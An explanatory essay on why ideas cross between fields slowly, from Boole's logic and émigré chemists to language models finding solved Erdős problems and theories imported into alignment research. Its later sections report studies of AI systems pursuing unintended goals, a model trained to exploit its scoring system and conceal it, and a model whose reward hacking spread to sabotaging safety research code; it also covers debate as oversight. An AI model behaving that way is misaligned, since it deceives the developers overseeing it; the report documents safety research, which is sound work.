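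How soon a result is taken up also depends on who might use it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) scores 852,919 papers twice by the same method, once using citations from other papers and once using citations from patents. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.09, where 1 would mean that they rank the papers identically. Scientists can take up a result at once while inventors ignore it. Similarly, logicians began to revise Boole's algebra within ten years, but engineers did not use it for another seventy.

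A variant of the method fits the joining of logic and relays better because it follows pairs of papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) identifies 1,196 pairs that other papers began to cite together only after a long delay. Most came from biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, followed by physics and computer science. But both papers in a pair can belong to the same field, and the number of pairs depends on a threshold the user chooses.

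### How far patents are from science

Patents offer another way to measure distance between fields. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones compared 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles and counted the fewest citations needed to get from one to the other. An article is one step away if a patent cites it directly, two steps away if no patent cites it but a one-step article does, and so on.

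They found that chains of citations connected 80 per cent of the research articles that had been cited at all to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents to an earlier article. The usual distance was two to four steps. Boole would fit this pattern if the data included old books. A patent that cites Shannon's 1938 paper is one step from Shannon, two from Couturat's textbook, which Shannon cites, and three from Boole, whose work Couturat discusses. The delay from Boole's 1854 book to Shannon's paper was 84 years, with 51 years between Boole's book and Couturat's and 33 between Couturat's and Shannon's paper.

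On this evidence, most research eventually reaches technology, mostly through intermediate work, without one person connecting the two directly. But a chain of citations is weak evidence of influence, because inventors and their lawyers cite documents for legal reasons, and a short chain between any two among millions of documents may mean very little.

Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that papers and patents right at the boundary had more impact than others within their own domains. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer later used data from the same project and found that patents closer to science are more novel but also more likely to be worth either very much or very little. Crossing the boundary therefore seems risky, but with a good average return. The best scientists and the richest firms may cross it more often, so these findings don't show that crossing itself adds value.

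### Managers with contacts in other groups

Citation data contain little information about people. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004), a sociologist at the University of Chicago, tested directly whether people who connect groups have better ideas. He studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company, asking each whom they discussed their work with and what one change would most improve the supply chain. Two senior managers then rated the 455 ideas he received from 1 to 5, without being told how well connected the people who proposed them were. If a judge dismissed an idea, Burt counted that rating as 0.

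Burt measured how closed each manager's circle was with a score he called network constraint. Suppose a manager divides her time equally among four people who never talk to one another. Each gets a quarter of her time, and the score is the sum of the squares:

4 × (1/4)² = 0.25

If the four also talk to each other as much as to her, each also reaches her indirectly through the other three. Each contact then counts for 1/4 + 3 × (1/4 × 1/4), or 0.4375, and the score rises to 4 × 0.4375², or about 0.77. Burt rescaled the scores so that the maximum is 100.

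| Network constraint | Mean value of the idea | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 (open circle) | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 (closed circle) | 1.5 | 43% |

The managers with open circles also held higher positions. When Burt accounted for rank, age and education together, open circles were still associated with better ideas, but the other characteristics no longer were. Managers with a constraint score of 30 had ideas rated about three quarters of a point higher on the five-point scale than managers with a score of 90. The whole model accounts for only 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so other factors must matter a good deal.

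The study is good evidence that open circles and good ideas are associated, but it isn't evidence that one causes the other, since people with good ideas may get invited to more conversations. Burt could partly check whether ability explains the result, because 114 of the managers had grades from the company's leadership programme. The grades didn't predict the value of their ideas, while constraint still did. But a course grade is a rough measure of ability, and the study covered only one function of one firm.

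Most managers who discussed their idea with anyone chose a close colleague from their own circle. Ten months later, Burt gave the new head of the supply chain a list of 100 top ideas and asked which managers had tried to win support for theirs. The head named 16. These managers generally had more open circles than the rest and had talked to more distant contacts. So even in a company that paid and promoted people for connecting groups, the ideas mostly stayed where they were. Like most of the managers who shared their ideas, Peirce turned to someone in his own circle when he confided his relay proposal to a former student in 1886.

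### The chemists Germany dismissed

Moving experts into some fields at random would test whether people cause faster uptake. The Nazi government's persecution of academics came close to such an experiment. In April 1933 it ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors, and in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied what happened to American chemistry when some of those dismissed arrived.

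Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues found these émigrés' American patents in 60 of the patent office's technology classes. Another 106 classes contained patents by other German chemists but none by the émigrés. These 106 classes serve as a control, because American chemists might have been catching up with Germany in every class. If patenting by US inventors had risen by 50 patents a year in the control classes and by 80 in the émigré classes, the estimated effect of the émigrés would be 30 patents a year.

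The émigrés' arrival raised patenting by US inventors in their classes by an estimated 31 per cent. Because the émigrés may have chosen fields that were about to boom in America, Moser and colleagues also used the patents that dismissed chemists held before 1933 to predict which classes émigrés would later enter. The chemists had picked those fields before the Nazis came to power, so American prospects after 1933 could not have influenced the choice. This method gives a larger effect, 71 per cent.

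The increase suggests that the émigrés ended up in less promising fields than they might have chosen. Some historical evidence supports this. Britain was the first refuge for many of the most prominent scientists, and the chemical company Du Pont turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

The study has two weak points. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held US patents, so a few careers define the émigré classes. And the estimate shrinks most when Moser and colleagues let each class continue its pre-1933 trend. If Jewish chemists in Germany had clustered in young fields that were going to grow anyway, both estimates would be too high, because using the pre-1933 patents doesn't correct for that.

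The effect is more believable because of how it came about. The growth came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes, rather than from greater productivity among American inventors already in these fields. People who had patented jointly with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s, as did their own co-inventors. This looks like teaching, which takes years to show results and then spreads without the teacher's involvement.

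The émigrés' role differs somewhat from a translator's, though, because they carried chemistry from one country to another, while Shannon carried logic into engineering. American chemists could already read German journals, and German chemists had been taking out US patents for years. If the émigrés still made a difference, they must have brought something that the published work did not convey, such as laboratory skills or a sense of which problems were worth working on. That supports the view that people matter more than publications, but someone who knows logic has less of this kind of knowledge to pass on than someone who knows how to run a difficult synthesis.

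Immigrant researchers don't always help those already working in a field. Moser and colleagues cite a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran of Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States. American mathematicians in the same fields published less afterwards, perhaps because they had to compete for journal space. The study did not cover researchers who were new to those fields, and in chemistry the growth came from such newcomers.

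### How a group can matter more than its members

Even if the émigrés as a group raised patenting by a third, each of them may have been replaceable. Suppose n people could each connect two fields, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The average wait for the connection is then about 50/n years.

| People able to make the connection | Average wait in years | Average wait with one person fewer |
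|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | no end |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 |

Going from one person to ten shortens the wait by 45 years, but losing one of the ten lengthens it by only about seven months. The popular story about Shannon can therefore be true when very few people are in a position to do the work, and Merton's view that discoveries usually have several potential discoverers can be true when more are. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and real people's chances differ enormously. Peirce's chance was probably close to zero, because he had no telephone exchange to design.

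We can't tell from the émigré study how many people there were for each job. Thirteen patent holders covered 60 classes, so some classes may have depended on a single professor. But Moser and colleagues also found that younger German chemists who were not yet professors were active in the same fields, and these chemists may have contributed to the effect.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tested the effect of losing one person more directly in 2010, by measuring what happened to co-authors after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. That is a substantial loss from one death, but far from a collapse, and the people closest to a scientist should be affected most. Still, we can't tell from a count of papers whether a particular idea arrived thirty years late because the one person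 who would have had it was dead.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Perhaps a systematic search can find a connection between two fields without anyone having to know both. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the classic example in 1986. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks in which the blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. Swanson found 34 articles on how certain changes in the blood, such as lower viscosity, might relieve the disease, and another 25 on how fish oil in the diet produces such changes. Together the articles implied that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, which nobody had proposed in print.

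The logic is the same as in the argument about Sue the archivist. One literature contains "A leads to B", the other contains "B leads to C", and no article contains "A leads to C". To find such gaps, a researcher starts with the disease, lists the bodily changes discussed in its literature, looks for substances that cause those changes, and keeps the ones not yet mentioned together with the disease. Following citations would not have worked, because nothing in the bibliographies of the two groups of articles suggested that they were related.

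*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) then reported a trial by doctors at Albany Medical College. They randomly gave 32 patients either twelve fish-oil capsules a day or olive oil as a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had which. They concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance of cold and delay the attacks. Swanson counted this as support for his approach. The trial was small, though, and the doctors said they ran it because the fatty acids in fish oil help blood vessels respond to poor circulation. They may well have had the idea without Swanson, which would make it one more independent discovery.

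Swanson still showed that an outsider to two specialities can find a plausible link between them by reading. He needed no training in either subject, though he had to read and judge the articles himself. Finding such links is difficult because there are so many candidates. A thousand specialities form almost half a million pairs, and most chains of the form A–B–C lead to something trivial or false.

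The method would probably not have linked Boole's algebra to relays either, because it depends on a shared middle term, like blood viscosity. Logicians wrote about classes and propositions, while relay engineers wrote about contacts and windings. The two subjects shared a pattern, A + A = A, but no engineer had published it before the 1930s. A search could have helped Nakashima, though, once he had equations to compare with those in Couturat's textbook.

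### Language models and the Erdős problems

Large language models are much better than a search for shared terms at matching the same idea in different words. The best-known evidence comes from the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, began to catalogue them on a website in 2023.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney put one of the problems on Bloom's list into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI, then tried others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke announced that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, turned this into a claim that the model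 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom as saying that "open" on the website meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, dismissed the model as having scraped answers off the internet. That is a fair verdict on the claim about new mathematics, but the corrected version is more interesting for the study of lags. A general-purpose program found published solutions that the person who kept the list had not noticed, which is the kind of help Nakashima lacked.

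Literature search is still a large part of what these tools do for mathematicians. According to a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved in the months after Sawhney's discovery, mostly by finding existing work. In many other cases the models combined known theorems into a solution, which is closer to translation. Models have also gone beyond search. According to Physics World, someone solved problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly, although Bloom told the magazine that AI does much better at some types of mathematics than others. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from September 2026, counts 652 of the 1,217 problems on the website as still unsolved.

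The ten solutions of October 2025 were forgotten results, but not from a distant field. There is less evidence about results from distant fields. In one case from November 2025, the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy used GPT-5 for a literature search that led from density estimation and convex geometry to multi-objective optimization, the study of how to balance conflicting goals. This is the kind of link between specialities that Swanson looked for, but it is a single success. Neither it nor the total of 100 shows how many searches found nothing or produced a false lead that an expert had to reject.

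The Erdős problems were also unusually easy to search for, because each has an exact statement and anyone who finds a paper can check whether it answers the question. A relay designer in 1920 had only a collection of circuits and a sense that some of them used too many contacts. Nakashima spent years sorting circuits before he could express the problem in equations that a search could match. Today's models would identify the problem immediately, but only because their training data includes Shannon and his successors. A fairer test would be to train a model only on work published through 1930, show it a few relay diagrams, and see whether it mentions Couturat.

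## Theories that translators have carried into alignment research

Researchers have also applied older theories to AI systems, much of it in alignment research, which tries to make these systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Nobody chooses the parameters one by one, so a network can work well without its developers understanding how. Shannon found circuits harder to design than to analyse, but with neural networks the analysis is harder because training produces the design.

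Three of the theories below come from outside alignment research. The fourth comes from agent foundations, the part of the field in which researchers look for mathematical accounts of agency, goals and reasoning. As with Boole's algebra, the lack of a translator can explain a delay only from the time when both the theory and the need for it existed.

| Theory | Published | Needed from about | First application to modern AI | Most a translator could have saved |
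|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics (physics) | 1989 | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years |
| Singular learning theory (statistics) | 2009 | 2012 | 2023 | 11 years |
| Interactive proofs (computer science) | 1985 | after 2018 | 2018 | none |
| Learned objectives (agent foundations) | 2019 | 2019 | 2021 | 2 years |

The dates when each theory was needed are rough judgements. Large neural networks became practical around 2012, and transformers, the type behind today's language models, date from 2017. Interactive proofs became a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people can't check. That translation came early, because hardly any such systems existed in 2018.

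### Guessing the state of a hidden process

Computational mechanics is a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes (Filan 2024, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*). In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed grouping all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call each group a causal state. Distinguishing between pasts in the same group doesn't improve prediction, but confusing pasts from different groups makes it worse. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that these groups give the smallest representation that still allows accurate prediction.

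Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who brought the theory to AI, came from other sciences. Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's in electrical and computer engineering from the University of California, Davis, according to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He had published on the theory with Crutchfield. Shai had spent more than a decade in neuroscience.

They worked with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between states nobody can see and emit a symbol at each move. Their simplest example repeats a three-step cycle, emitting 0, then 1, then a random digit. Its states are S0, S1 and SR, named after what each emits next. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out where in the cycle the process is.

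At the start, each state has probability 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it can't have come from S0. It came either from S1, with weight 1/3, or from SR, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, because SR emits a 1 only half the time. Dividing each weight by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 for S1 and 1/3 for SR. After emitting the digit, the process moved from S1 to SR or from SR to S0, so the observer should now give SR a probability of 2/3 and S0 a probability of 1/3.

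In general, let η be the row of state probabilities, and let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting the observed digit. The new row is ηT divided by the sum of ηT's entries. Researchers call this row a belief state.

| Digits seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
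| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first, third and fourth rows give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the one after it. Even a network that learned only to predict the next digit has to keep track of this difference, or it will predict badly one step later.

### Finding the probabilities inside a network

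Transformers consist of layers, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their components exchange information through a shared "residual stream". At each position in a text, this is a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on a hidden Markov process would hold the belief state in this list. They looked for a single formula of the form

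b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list, b is the row of probabilities, and W and c are constants that must serve for every sequence.

Their first test used a process with three states and three symbols, and a small network with 64 numbers in its residual stream. The possible belief states of this process form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The formula recovered the fractal from the network's numbers. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the formula alone.

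Their second process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1, the same function as a staircase light with two switches. It has 36 belief states, many with the same odds for the next digit. Distances between belief states in the network closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched distances between next-digit odds much less closely (0.31). The network had therefore kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained to predict only the next digit.

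This doesn't follow from the mathematics alone, because someone had already set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solves the second task perfectly without storing the probabilities in such a simple form. Ordinary training happens to find the simple form, at least for processes this small. The 2024 experiments also did not establish whether the network uses the probabilities or merely contains them.

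Another difficulty was that a full belief state needs nearly as many dimensions as there are hidden states, so ordinary language would need far more than any residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could use fewer dimensions by tracking independent processes separately. They ran five such processes at once, each with a three-dimensional state, and gave the network one combined symbol per step. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about ten, although it had room for more.

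Separate tracking also works when the processes influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two processes so that each one's output was the other's input. They recovered both belief states almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced the numbers for one process with those from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the replacement implied. This is good evidence that the network uses the probabilities, though the method did not work on every process they tried.

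### From toy processes to ordinary text

The strongest test on general-purpose language models so far is by Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden Markov models and written with the letters F, Q and V. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models themselves, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. A simple formula again recovered the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and the language model. Inserting a different belief state shifted the predictions to match it, while inserting an unrelated one did not.

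The models' predictions were less impressive. One of the larger models was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that looks back only three to five letters, so the model contained more information than reached its output. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, so it is unclear how the models handle harder ones.

Evidence from natural text is much weaker, because nobody knows the true hidden states of English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore planted a known hidden state. He had a language model write ordinary text while he nudged it in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each word or part of a word, the nudge had a 5 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring direction. A small network trained on the resulting text encoded the matching probabilities with an R² of 0.49. But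 a second network, trained on text in which the nudge could jump to any other direction, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 from having learned the ring.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, without planting anything in it. He found 13 groups of features whose values seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape, as belief states would. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. One of the five, which seems to track whether a text is in the first or third person, also gave the best results when he used it to steer the model's writing. However, steering with randomly assembled groups worked about as well as steering with most of the real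 ones, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

None of these papers reports that a developer has changed how it trains or checks a deployed model. Researchers have applied the theory to models that people use, but only to study them after release.

### Measuring how flat a solution is

Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book. Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameters produce different behaviour, but this isn't true of neural networks. If a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, setting a = 2 and b = 3 has the same effect as setting a = 1 and b = 6. Statisticians call such models singular, and the classical formulas that judge complexity by counting parameters fail for them.

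Watanabe's replacement measures how much room there is around a solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the plainest definition. Take all the nearby parameters whose loss is within c of the minimum, and let V(c) be their volume. As c shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

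With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is at most c when w lies between −√c and √c. The width of this region is 2c^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Dividing c by 10,000 shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The second solution is flatter, so it can be specified less precisely. A model with d parameters that all matter independently, like w in the first example, has λ = d/2. In a neural network, the effects of many parameters overlap, so λ can be much smaller.

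Watanabe's free energy formula shows why this matters for learning. Given n examples, a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameters by how well they fit, prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.02 higher than another but a coefficient lower by 10. The simpler solution wins as long as 0.02n is less than 10 ln n, which is up to about 4,200 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate one wins. The formula therefore predicts that learning can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates.

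Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer in Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland, who trained in physics, helped bring the theory into alignment research. Watanabe had already developed it partly for neural networks, and he and Miki Aoyagi had worked out coefficients for some simple ones. But researchers lacked a way to measure λ in a large network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Edmund Lau, Murfet and colleagues, supplied one. The method takes many small random steps around a trained network and measures the average rise in loss, which is smaller if the solution is flat.

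The first task was to check the estimates against known answers. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) did this for deep linear networks, a simplified type of network, with up to 100 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues then tracked λ while training a language model with about three million parameters, and used changes in λ to divide the training into five stages. In one stage, for example, the model learned common pairs of words, and in a later one it learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The measurement could show when something inside a network was changing, but the researchers needed other methods to find out what.

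Recent work tries to influence training as well as describe it. A network might learn to check brackets by counting them or by tracking how they nest, and both methods can fit the training data perfectly. *Patterning* (2026) treats the coefficient as a target in such cases, because it determines which of the solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner favours. If this worked on large models, developers could choose training data that favours the method they want.

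But the theory is best understood for Bayesian learning, and developers train networks by gradient descent. If gradient descent tends toward different solutions, λ would still describe the solutions but could mislead a developer about which one training will find. No one can check the estimates directly for a production model, because mathematicians have exact values only for special types of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still deals with upper limits for three-layer networks. The theory remains a research tool, with no reported role in training or checking a deployed model.

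### Two debaters and a weak judge

An interactive proof lets someone with limited computing power check a claim by questioning a far more powerful party who may be lying. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed training AI with a version of it. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who takes the place of the weak checker, and training rewards the winner.

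An opponent can make a claim easier for a judge to check, such as the total of a list of 1,024 numbers. Alice states a total, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then give totals for the first and second halves of the list, and the judge checks that they add up to her overall total. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and so on. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023.

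Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. A judge who can do only a modest amount of work can use a single written proof to settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. With two debaters who argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger and includes working out who wins from a given position in many board games. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

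The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, each claimed it showed a different digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. When they revealed six pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 per cent.

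Language models later made it possible to run debates in words. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. But much of the benefit may have come from the judges' lack of access to the stories. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year, debate gave mixed results where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

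A more basic problem had appeared by 2020. Bob could refute Alice's sum because he could work out which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice gives an argument with 100 difficult steps, one of which contains a hidden error that neither she nor Bob can locate. If Bob must pick a step at random, he has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. He may know the conclusion is false and still lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

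Irving and other theorists offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability and no longer has to find the error. Alice then chooses one of these claims and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Bob can't tell where the error is, he can spread his doubt over all the smaller claims.

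The method requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in Bob's probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be right is too fragile. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 per cent, but at 99 per cent for each step, it falls to 37 per cent. The paper's example of a better argument concerns a software change, for which Alice supplies so many overlapping tests that the code is probably correct even if Bob doubts any single test.

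Under this condition, the paper proves that an honest prover can always win, and that an honest estimator can win on average without much more computing power than a dishonest prover. When Alice's argument is unstable, the judge rejects it, even if it is right. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it could make the method useless for subjects in which true claims have only long, fragile proofs, and nobody knows how common those subjects are.

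The 2025 result is a set of proofs, not a training experiment. Theorists have kept working on debate, for example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Irving and colleagues sketched how a developer could use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. There is no public sign that any developer has used debate to train a deployed model.

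### Systems that learn the wrong goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues drew a different kind of correspondence, between training and what a trained network might do. Training searches for parameters that do well by some measure, and they pointed out that the resulting network might itself search for actions that do well by a measure of its own. They called the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. The two measures may differ, and making them agree is the problem of "inner alignment".

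The paper offered definitions and arguments but no theorems, and it gave no test for whether a network contains a search. Later experiments therefore tested a weaker claim, that a network can behave competently in a new situation while pursuing something its developers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with a video game called CoinRun. During training, the program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels reduced the problem considerably. In another game, the program needed keys to open chests and had trained with more chests than keys. When given more keys than chests,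 it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found a similar error in a language model. They gave it examples of working out sums with two unknown numbers by first asking the user for each. Given a sum with no unknowns, the model still responded with a question, such as what 6 was.

These results don't show that the programs contained a search, because a program that had simply learned to run right would behave the same way in CoinRun as one that searched for routes to the wall. The experimenters made the idea testable by dropping learned optimization, the part that gave the 2019 paper its title. Whether the translation succeeded depends on what one wanted from it. It gives developers a reason to vary the training situations, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would plan to hide its goal.

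In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. An audit can therefore find a hidden objective that somebody has planted, though one that arose by accident might be harder to recognise.

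This is the only one of the four ideas that has clearly reached deployed models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published an assessment that included tests for hidden goals. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research code 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic said it had started using this method to train Claude.

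A developer might have checked for unwanted goals even without the 2019 paper. But Hubinger had moved to Anthropic, where he could work on the company's own models, much as Shannon had moved to Bell Labs. The idea also needed no new mathematics. A tester can look for an unintended goal by changing the situation and watching what the system does, whereas using λ or a belief state requires a measurement that few developers have a routine reason to make.

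## Whether alignment research is short of translators

A physicist, a neuroscientist and a geometer helped bring established theories into alignment research, but no developer has reported using those theories to train or check a deployed model. More people like them might find other useful theories or make these more practical. Several researchers have argued that the field lacks people who connect ideas, but often they did not mean translators.

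### From philosophy to mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, did much of the early work in agent foundations. In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, argued that the problems of building a safe and beneficial AI pass through the three stages in his title. His model was the study of causes. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether people can identify causes without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observation is sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that finds causes in a dataset within seconds.

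Suppose that burnt toast and a faulty sensor can each set off a smoke alarm, and that toast burns equally often with and without a fault. Among the times when the alarm sounded, the two are linked, because if nobody burnt any toast, a fault is the likely explanation. If the alarm had caused both, or had come between them in a chain, they would instead be linked in the full records and unlinked among the times when the alarm sounded. So the records alone show which way the causes run, provided that nothing unrecorded affects them.

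In this scheme, Boole took logic from philosophy to mathematics, and Shannon took it on to engineering. A translator usually does Shannon's part. Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at that part and much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". So his essay is mainly an argument for more people like Boole.

He illustrated the difficulty with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction. It weights every computer program that would have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. After 010101, a program that repeats 01 forever might be ten bits shorter than one that prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 coming next.

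Some sophisticated thinkers had claimed that this solves the problem of induction, and Muehlhauser replied that it falls short for "relatively subtle reasons". One well-known difficulty is that the recipe covers only worlds that a computer could simulate, but no computer can carry out the full recipe. It therefore has no exact hypothesis for a world that contains the predictor itself, and every real AI system is part of the world it predicts.

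### Explaining other people's results

In April 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, asking for people who can work out what someone else's mathematics means and explain it clearly. He gave the example of his own result about abstraction, which he posted roughly two months after working it out because the explanation took so long to write. Even then he thought the explanation was mediocre, and he still had no good account of why the result was interesting.

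Wentworth described two jobs. An independent distiller explains published work, as Rob Miles does in his videos. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or team and regularly writes up their thinking, as Mark Xu had done for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Both need to invent examples and find the intuitive story behind a proof. They also have to do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to.

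Wentworth had asked for skilled distillers. Many people responded, but the field mostly gained distillations rather than people skilled at writing them, and a reader who later reviewed the essay found only some of the results great and many disappointing. Contests and training programmes had begun to set distillation as an exercise, so beginners wrote much of it while still learning the material.

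A distiller's job is closer to Couturat's than to Shannon's. Couturat's textbook had been available in English for 23 years when Shannon wrote his thesis. Better explanations make translation easier, but they don't give anyone a reason to attempt it.

### What employers asked for

Interviews with employers provide more direct evidence. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), written for the training programme MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link current experiments with theory, and the report's examples include Christiano and Hubinger. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

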